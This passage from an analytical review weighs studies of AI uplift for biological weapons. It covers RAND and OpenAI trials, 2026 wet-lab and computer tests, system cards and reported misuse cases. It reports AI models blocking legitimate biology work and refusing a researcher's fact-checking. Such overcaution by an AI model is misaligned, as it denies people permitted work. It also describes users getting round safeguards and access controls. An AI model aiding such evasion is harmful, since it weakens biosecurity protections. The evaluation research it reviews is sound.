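Marcus noted that on one question, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. He read this as a fourfold increase in success. But if five of the 50 experts would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. He also singled out this question after seeing the results for all five questions.

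There is a reasonable case for some correction. OpenAI presented five measures side by side and did not say it had chosen accuracy as the main one beforehand. If GPT-4 had made people faster but no more accurate, speed might have become the headline result. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and make it easier to reach significance. But correcting for all 50 comparisons was harsh, because accuracy was the natural thing to test and the measures overlap. The correction also fit poorly with OpenAI's aim of building a tripwire, because it makes missing a real danger more likely, and OpenAI argued in the same publication that a miss could be much worse than a false alarm.

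Marcus was right that the footnote deserved more prominence. The result is best read as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 made people somewhat more accurate, but a second study was needed to confirm this. Marcus proposed one with a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers would publicly commit to in advance.

However, larger groups carry a risk specific to this field, because every participant learns something about how to make a biological weapon. OpenAI limited its sample size partly for that reason.

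### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

People stated both findings more strongly as they repeated them, starting with RAND and OpenAI themselves. Mouton and colleagues wrote in their report that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In a catalogue summary of the report, RAND wrote that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The word "measurably" keeps some of that caution, but the researchers had measured the quality of plans, not the risk of an attack. RAND went further in its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), writing that the results suggested that "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state group.

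Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted a flat statement from RAND's report and press release that language models "do not increase the risk". Walsh thought this might overstate the results, since RAND had only studied whether people could write a plan. Walsh made the same complaint about OpenAI, which had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything with it.

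The news site DailyAI reported that RAND had confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a chatbot might save an attacker some time but that the laboratory work was the hard part. LeCun may be right, but nobody in RAND's exercise did any laboratory work, so it could not confirm his claim.

OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" was already too strong, because the gain of 0.88 points was an estimate and the true effect could have been larger. Bloomberg, in a passage that Marcus quotes, changed "uplift" to "risk" and reported that GPT-4 posed at most a slight risk. An article headed *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the additional risk "negligible" and GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". Semafor's headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, was more accurate. The article also repeated Gizmodo's suspicion that OpenAI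 was trying to calm lawmakers. AI companies thus attract suspicion for playing down the danger as well as for playing it up.

Researchers have also misreported the studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* said that all the studies comparing AI models with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's teams with a model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that RAND had tested GPT-4, but RAND never disclosed whether it had.

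Small null results are still treated as evidence of no effect. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial that compared how well the company's new model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices write plans. Citing the small sample and an outlier, Reflection said it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift", but a small sample is a reason to leave the question open.

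Overstating a null result can damage credibility, just as overstating a danger can. In 2025 RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title contradicts the 2024 newsletter. Anyone who remembered only the newsletter might think RAND had reversed itself. Readers of the 2024 report would have less reason to think so, because it covered only the models of summer 2023 and included a warning that later ones might differ.

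### Safeguards and other limits

The day after RAND's newsletter went out, Lizka (2024) posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on pandemics and AI risk debate. Lizka had helped to spread the earlier warnings and thought it important to publicise the negative result too. In the comments, Chris Leong pointed out that RAND had tested models with their safeguards on. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so the result might not apply to open models.

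The commenter aogara agreed that RAND should have included a model without safeguards, but doubted that it would have changed much, because the black team had known how to get round the safeguards and had succeeded by reading papers. This is weak evidence, since it concerns a single team that RAND scored differently from the rest. Jeff Kaufman suggested that the team's high score might be noise, or that people who are good at defeating safeguards may also be good at devising ways to cause harm. Also, the results of a team that barely relied on its model can't show what a model without safeguards would add.

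Another commenter in Lizka's thread wanted a similar exercise with "Bad Llama", a version of Llama 2 without safeguards, or with an open model that the teams had altered themselves. That would have filled the gap in RAND's study while keeping the internet-only group that the second MIT paper lacked. Five days after the discussion began, OpenAI published a study close to this, in which experts used a version of GPT-4 without safeguards and an internet-only group worked on the same questions. The experts with GPT-4 made the largest gains in either study. This fits Leong's concern, but the difference between experts and students makes it impossible to be sure that the lack of safeguards was the reason.

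Walsh pointed out other limits. Numerical scores don't show why plans fail, and two equally bad plans may fail for different reasons. In OpenAI's scoring, people who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps, so someone with a single gap in their knowledge could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. A model that helped with later steps might appear useless. Walsh's objection that OpenAI used only one scenario is not quite right, because the five questions dealt with different agents and processes. OpenAI's study was still narrower than RAND's, since participants answered set questions and could not choose their own approach.

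It is harder to decide who should run such studies. Walsh observed that people will suspect a conflict of interest when AI companies test their own products, but outside researchers may not have access to unreleased or modified models. For example, only OpenAI could have supplied the unguarded GPT-4.

### Which of the 2023 claims survived

The two studies weigh most heavily against the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already gave capable planners a dramatic advantage over people with a search engine, though hardly anyone had made that claim explicitly. RAND's interval makes such an effect unlikely, at least with safeguards on. In OpenAI's study, even experts using a model without safeguards gained less than a point out of ten on average, though the true gain may have been larger.

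Amodei had told senators that existing models gave partial and unreliable help, and both RAND's chat logs and OpenAI's small gains largely fit that account. Tests of 2023 models could not refute his forecast for the next two to three years, or the MIT group's prediction that future open models would become dangerous, because both were about models that did not exist yet.

The MIT group's defence of its second paper fared worse. Gopal and colleagues had suggested that models help people judge an idea's feasibility quickly, but OpenAI's study, the first to measure speed directly, found no time savings for experts or students. The suggestion may still be right, since answering a set question in 20 to 30 minutes differs from exploring an idea from scratch.

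The studies barely tested the fear that chatbots would turn people with no training into attackers. RAND's main teams were supposed to include someone with a background in biology, its two inexperienced teams had no comparison group, and OpenAI's students had all studied some biology.

OpenAI also reported that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and guessed that the bigger obstacles were expertise and access to a laboratory. This weakens the claim that chatbots add much to what people can already find, but it strengthens the case for synthesis screening, which applies wherever an attacker got the information.

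The 2023 authors had mostly hedged their claims, so they could accept both null results without withdrawing much. People who heard those claims from news reports or alarmed senators often heard them without the hedges, and had more reason to feel misled. But at least one reader in Lizka's thread, Tom McGrath, wrote that seeing RAND publish its null result was a reason to trust research on the dangers of language models more. He was disappointed that it was getting much less attention than papers with worse comparison groups or none.

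## What have studies since 2024 found?

The null results of January 2024 did not settle what later models could do. In 2025, as newer models were released, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out uplift, and OpenAI expected to reach a similar point soon. Since then, researchers have found a large effect among people working at a computer but little or none among those working at a laboratory bench.

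### Why the companies acted in 2025

By 2025 models had become much better at practical biology questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain why that test is so hard in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 on the shortest questions and one time in a thousand on the longest. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or an AI. They averaged about 22 per cent, and o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists.

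If a model fails a benchmark of simple laboratory questions, it can hardly coach anyone through the work, so its developer can rule out serious uplift without running a trial. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but still does not know whether a novice could use the answers.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on "AI Safety Level 3", a set of protections that includes measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution. After its tests, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education make such weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices found notable uplift in acquiring a weapon, but they also note that earlier uplift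 studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

A month later, OpenAI warned that its next models might help people with little or no scientific training make biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" risk level in the company's safety framework.

"We cannot rule out uplift" is a much weaker claim than "we found uplift". RAND could not have ruled out a modest benefit in 2024 either, because its study was too small. The companies had decided that the chance of a catastrophe justified extra safeguards. That decision may well have been sensible, but it is not further evidence that the danger exists.

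In a paper RAND published on 31 December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They said safety tests were falsely reassuring because they assumed that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop such users, and they cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. They also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 about producing a virus, and judged the guidance accurate.

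Their paper shows that the models could put a good deal of practical knowledge into words. But Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer. No novice tried to follow the instructions, and nobody tried the same task with a search engine. The bomb-maker's case shows that determined people sometimes teach themselves difficult skills, which is evidence that the barrier is lower than many people think. He did it without a language model, so his case is not evidence that AI lowers the barrier.

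### The wet-lab trial

Two months later, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the trial in which 153 novices did the laboratory work themselves. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly split them into two groups.

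The group with AI could switch between the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off. This addresses one of the main objections to RAND's 2024 study, that the safeguards might have hidden how useful the models really were.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of people who completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent with AI, 6.6 per cent without). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62).

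Fewer people succeeded than almost anyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. In a separate survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, had forecast 12 per cent and 27 per cent. The survey respondents clearly overestimated how many people with AI would finish. The trial can't show that they were wrong about the relative benefit, because its interval just about allows for the ratio of 2.25 they predicted. With so few successes, the trial had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds.

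The secondary results look better for AI. More people with AI succeeded at four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was on the first core task, which 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group completed (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference by the usual standard (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons, so one could easily have reached significance by chance. Also, people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample of those who began it.

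Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without having started it. If AI mainly helps people to begin, the AI group will be ahead at many later steps too. Helping people to begin could still matter, because someone who has begun might finish if given longer than eight weeks.

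Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of any benefit at about 85 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.3, even though more people in the internet group had finished them. This estimate favoured AI because the model uses results from each task to inform the others, and the AI group did better on most of the five. Combining tasks this way is a reasonable use of sparse data, but the researchers chose the model after their main analysis had shown no clear benefit, so a new trial would have to confirm the result.

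Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. Two in five of those with AI never gave a model a photograph, and people who used the models more did no better at the first core task. Participants may have needed more training, or watching someone do the work may teach more than reading about it.

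The trial suggests that Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards before its model could give most novices dramatic help, since Opus 4 was among the models available. Precautions are supposed to be taken early, though a critic could call this one a false alarm. But the data are also compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

### The computer-based study

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, reported a much larger effect. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each typically did one long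 computing task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

People with AI models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which makes the improvement sound slightly larger than it was. Odds compare successes with failures, so a success rate of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. The success rate with models was just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times the rate of about 5 per cent without them.

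| | Wet-lab trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours a task |
| Success means | Completing three laboratory tasks | Getting hard biology problems right |
| Success with internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with language models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |
| Effect of the models | 0.79 (ratio of rates) | 4.16 (ratio of odds) |
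| 95 per cent interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5 per cent with the internet and 28 per cent with models, while the experts scored 22 per cent. With models, the novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

The exception to the pattern was a long virology task, on which people with models scored 53 per cent and people without them 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, the models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right knowledge. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is hard to interpret.

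The study is stronger evidence about the questions than about people, because only ten participants answered most of the written ones and nobody knows how well they represent other novices. Zhang and colleagues also overstate a finding about safeguards. They write in the abstract that 89.6 per cent of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. In the body of the paper, the same figure covers people who gave no indication of difficulty, some of whom may have had difficulty but not mentioned it.

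### Why both results can be true

The two intervals don't overlap, since one ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63. The results would contradict each other if the studies had measured the same thing. Better models can't explain the difference in results, because o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were available in both studies.

A more likely explanation is that a model could do most of the computer-based work by itself. On many of the benchmarks, models working alone outperformed novices using models. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. A participant could therefore improve a great deal by repeating the model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On such tasks, an uplift study partly remeasures the model's own benchmark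 performance, which is lower when a novice relays the answers.

In the laboratory, participants had to notice what was going wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and carry out the advice themselves, so they could not just hand in the model's answer. They also had to know when not to trust it. In the computer-based study, participants who used models and said they were completely certain were right only about 45 per cent of the time. A wrong answer does more damage in a laboratory than in a quiz, because it can waste several days and block every later step.

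In a long project, good and bad advice can also cancel out. If AI raises the success rate at one stage by half, but misleads people at another and cuts the success rate there by a third, the same proportion of people will finish as before. Something like this may have happened in the wet-lab trial, where people with AI did better at the first core task but slightly worse at completing the second.

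Neither study supports conclusions about what the other tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their participants never touched any equipment, and the researchers acknowledge that what happens in a physical laboratory is an urgent open question. The wet-lab trial also doesn't show that language models can't give novices expert-level information.

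### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people have taken the wet-lab result as proof that tacit knowledge is important. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined that explanation by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the second core task, in which participants had to choose the right components and method before doing any hands-on work. A good enough model could solve that problem without a laboratory.

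Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly four in five people who knew what to do failed to do it, which suggests that they lacked the practical skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had hedged by requesting several options, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not work, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable approach, including the 12 who succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21.

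This attributes much of the failure to the models' advice rather than the participants' skill, since a person who starts with the wrong components will fail however skilled they are. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often gave incorrect answers on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. Bad advice of this kind can disappear in a year, while tacit knowledge improves slowly, if at all, from one model to the next.

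But the reanalysis doesn't prove that better advice would have produced uplift. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so hands-on skill remained a serious obstacle. Those who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful or able than the others. If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable approach and done equally well, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, and it covers only one of the three tasks they had to complete.

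SecureBio also has a stake in the answer because it created the Virology Capabilities Test and helped to run the computer-based study. Both seem more relevant to real danger if a lack of advice is the main obstacle. The recount looks sound. The prediction that current models would help novices more is plausible, but only a trial of novices using those models can test it.

### What companies report about the models of 2026

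The models have improved a lot since those trials. Companies publish much of the evidence in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology uplift trial in which people without AI scored 0.27 out of 1 on average. The top score was 0.68, with Mythos Preview working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. The gain is large, but four critical errors would probably be enough to make a real project fail.

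Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as between the two, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the same range, again with some uncertainty.

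Anthropic's claims about uplift have become much stronger since 2025. That year the company said only that it could not rule uplift out, but in August 2026 it wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". OpenAI has moved in the same direction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, rates both models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities.

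Outside tests support the view that AI models are very capable, although progress is uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that Sol outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio also found that an early version of Astra rarely refused one category of dangerous request when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused these requests every time.

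Advocates can easily make such results sound broader than they are. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. That description is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the wet-lab trial could easily think the controlled trials showed that AI helps people actually acquire the weapons.

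Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 blocked so much legitimate biology that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent in August, while still restricting sensitive work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, tried to use AI agents to check the facts in a review of AI and biosecurity. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the company's current compromise, in which everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying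 model.

### Five cases of possible misuse

Controlled tests cannot show whether anyone would use a model to develop a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases, drawn from the company's own users, of research that could have supported biological weapons. Three concerned viruses and two concerned venoms or toxins. The users had concealed that they were in places where Anthropic does not offer its services.

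The help they received varied widely. In one of the virus cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the models had mostly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic's filters blocked little of the work on venoms and toxins, because they were designed mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

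Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and the same research could lead to medicines or vaccines. The company also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presented the cases as evidence of sensitive research by state-linked groups that routinely get around its access controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

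Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, read Anthropic's document before its release. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may know more than Anthropic published, but the published cases don't establish that anyone was developing a weapon. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted Anthropic's full caveat about imminence.

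The five cases are good evidence that scientists in sensitive fields want to use these models and will go to some trouble to do so. They provide little evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. They also have almost no bearing on novices using chatbots, who featured in most of the 2023 warnings and in both of the February studies. Any danger they point to comes from trained people with laboratories and institutions behind them, who may benefit more than beginners from a model that drafts a research plan in an hour.

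### From test scores to risk

Turner's review deals mainly with how far these tests are from estimating real-world risk, and the newest tests don't obviously come closer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a laboratory workflow it can carry out alone, but only in simulation and with harmless organisms. These tests may be very informative about how AI could speed up expert research, but they provide little evidence about uplift in the sense used in the earlier trials, because they leave out the human user.

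GovAI has tried to model one scenario, in which a single attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model starts with the number of people who could make a suitable virus, then estimates how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die. Luca Righetti, who built the model, was also a senior author of the wet-lab trial.

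Righetti considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology to make a complex virus, and helps attackers write plans that an expert panel would rate "satisfactory". Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But the 90 per cent range for the 1 per cent estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so people who agreed on exactly what AI could do could still disagree about the risk by a factor of nearly 90.

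The model helps show what the wet-lab result means for risk. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI in that trial runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes Righetti's threshold of a ten-point increase. The trial could not exclude a doubling from 6.6 to 13 per cent, but that would also fall short of the threshold. The AI models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not crossed it for people like the participants. The comparison is rough, because most participants had not yet finished a degree and the tasks were simpler than making a dangerous virus from start to finish.

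Small changes matter more if they affect people who are already close to success. Righetti estimates that about 20 per cent of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make such a virus without AI, and that a capable AI coach might raise this to 40 per cent. This group is small compared with the hundreds of millions of people who have less training, but the people in the five misuse cases resemble it most. Trials with novices can't test Righetti's estimate.

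### Was Amodei's 2023 forecast right?

In July 2023, Amodei warned that AI without safeguards might fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. The wet-lab trial came close to testing the early end of that forecast, because it began on 26 June 2025, a month before the warning's second anniversary, and used models with their safety classifiers off. The models did not fill in all the pieces for novices, and on one of the core tasks they often supplied the wrong piece.

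By the third anniversary of Amodei's prediction, the models were much better, and Anthropic's account of them comes close to what he predicted. The company judges that its strongest models can meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. This is still less than the prediction that models would "fill in all the missing pieces", and Amodei runs the company making the judgement. The largest public laboratory trial covers models only up to August 2025.

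Amodei's forecast seems to have been right about the direction but too early if judged at two years. At three years, it looks partly right based on Anthropic's own evidence, but outsiders have no comparable trial to check it against.

The predicted date has moved for other people too. Bettelheim and Owens reported in September 2026 that the Institute for Security and Technology had surveyed over a hundred national security specialists, and 70 per cent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think AI already increases the risk with people who expect it to on the same timescale that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023.

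## How did scientists and biosecurity specialists react?

Biosecurity specialists were arguing about their field's priorities, and who funded them, years before ChatGPT existed, so claims about AI can't explain all the distrust that became public in 2023. Specialists also distrusted different things. One might doubt the evidence on chatbots without objecting to the foundation that funded some of it, or resent the foundation but still want DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

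### Doubts from before ChatGPT

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, was an early critic. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), she remarked that bioterrorism seemed to be back in fashion. The new attention followed warnings from Gates, a philanthropist who had only recently turned to the subject from global health, whereas earlier bursts had followed real incidents such as the anthrax letters of 2001.

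In 2019 Lentzos published *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, an article about Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for the second MIT paper. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the same name quotes the article's main warning, that heavy investment in one kind of risk might "irreversibly transform" how the field thinks, what it studies and which policies it proposes. Lentzos added that the foundation had become powerful faster than academics could examine its effects. After talking to biosecurity researchers, the person who started the discussion was much more inclined to think that a single funder could steer a whole field, but noted that Lentzos listed few concrete harms.

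Part of this disagreement is about priorities, which no study could settle. Lentzos considered a global biological catastrophe extremely unlikely. A funder can agree and still make preventing one its top priority, because a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million people works out at 100,000 deaths a year on average. Work on smaller, likelier dangers then has to compete with that goal for money.

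The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the risk estimates themselves. Part 13 of his *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) challenges Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Ord had argued in an interview that as biotechnology spreads, the number of people able to use it could grow by a factor of thousands or millions, making it more likely that one of them would want to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

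Suppose one person in 100 million wants to do such harm. If 10,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them wants to is about one in 10,000. If ten million people have the means, it is nearly one in ten. The argument depends heavily on how rare the wish to do harm is, which nobody knows, and on whether people who acquire the skill are as likely as anyone else to have that wish. People made this argument about cheap biotechnology until 2023, when they began making it about chatbots instead. Uplift studies can show how much the number of capable people grows, but not how many of them mean harm.

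Earlier in the series, Thorstad had written that experts widely think biological threats are unlikely to end humanity this century. That may be true, but Thorstad relied on a few small groups of experts, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

By the end of 2023 the argument about funding had reached Washington. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published late that year, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen AI and biosecurity researchers who were sceptical of effective altruism's influence. Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded and financed, was paying for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices. It had also given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on both subjects.

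One biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". Another said Washington had skipped the research into whether there is any risk, and that people were treating repeated claims as evidence. Two more said they had seen little or no evidence that AI models, current or future, would significantly raise biological risks.

All of these critics spoke anonymously because they feared losing money or suffering retaliation. Politico doesn't say whether the same people appear more than once, so there may have been four critics or as few as two. Readers can't check what the critics know or whether they compete for the same grants. But if people keep quiet because one foundation supports their employers, published criticism will understate the distrust. The interviews are good evidence that some specialists distrusted the funder, but not of how many did.

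Nancy Connell spoke to Politico under her own name. She is a professor emerita at Rutgers, where she chairs a medical school committee on research that others could misuse, according to IAP's *Nancy Connell*, a biography from a network of science academies. She had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and she told Politico that her superiors there had repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant ignoring other topics. She said they were explicit that the aim was to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. Connell also called effective altruism a cult, which probably made her more specific charge easier to dismiss.

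A spokesperson replied that the center's work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that the foundation had not funded the center to work on existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity. The spokesperson said the center had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy had not paid for.

This reply partly answers a different charge, because Connell had spoken of catastrophic risks, a much wider category than existential ones. A research centre can also choose its subject long before it receives a grant and still focus on it more afterwards to keep the money. Internal documents or other former employees might have shown whether this happened, but the article quotes neither.

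The remark about a single meeting was soon out of date. The Center for Health Security lists four submissions to federal bodies on AI between March and September 2024, along with a summary of a paper on which biological capabilities to look for when testing AI models. A critic could see the funder's influence in this work, though federal bodies were asking for comments on AI at the time, and a biosecurity centre with no such funder might have answered them too.

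Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, denied that a focus on catastrophes meant dismissing other research. He said the foundation's work on pandemics had once been "derided as speculative", but that when COVID emerged it wished it had done more sooner. Data on catastrophes are bound to be limited, he added, because the catastrophes haven't happened yet. He also acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement".

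COVID is a good reason to spend money on pandemic preparedness, but it isn't evidence about whether a chatbot helps an attacker. The scarcity of data on catastrophes also doesn't excuse a missing comparison group, because researchers can still ask a second group of people to use a search engine instead.

Staff at the think tank FAI disagreed about effective altruism. Zach Graves, then its executive director, told Politico that effective altruists put too much weight on very unlikely risks. Samuel Hammond, its senior economist, defended them as sincere and "way ahead of the curve on AI". Despite this disagreement, FAI helped to organise the 2026 open letter for mandatory synthesis screening, one of the oldest demands in biosecurity.

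### What critics found when they checked the evidence

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was angry about a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers, which suggested that language models could greatly speed up the development of biological weapons. Raji told Politico that anyone who looked into it for a minute would see that the same information was on Google.

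Raji was right that nobody had shown the chatbot to be better than a search engine. Raji's objection also included the claim that it was no better, which had not yet been tested. Null results from RAND and OpenAI a few weeks later were compatible with that claim, but both studies were too small to establish it. The claim no longer holds for every kind of task. In the computer-based study of February 2026, novices with language models got about three and a half times as many hard biology problems right as novices with only the internet.

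In *Propaganda or Science*, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn made a more systematic check, examining every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. The blogger found that none gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest relied on a single experiment without a control group.

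This check exposes a common problem with citations. If four papers rely on a fifth, a reader may count five sources when there is only one experiment. 1a3orn's title also raises a question about motive, but readers can't determine motive from citations. People may cite weak evidence to mislead, or because they are alarmed and in a hurry.

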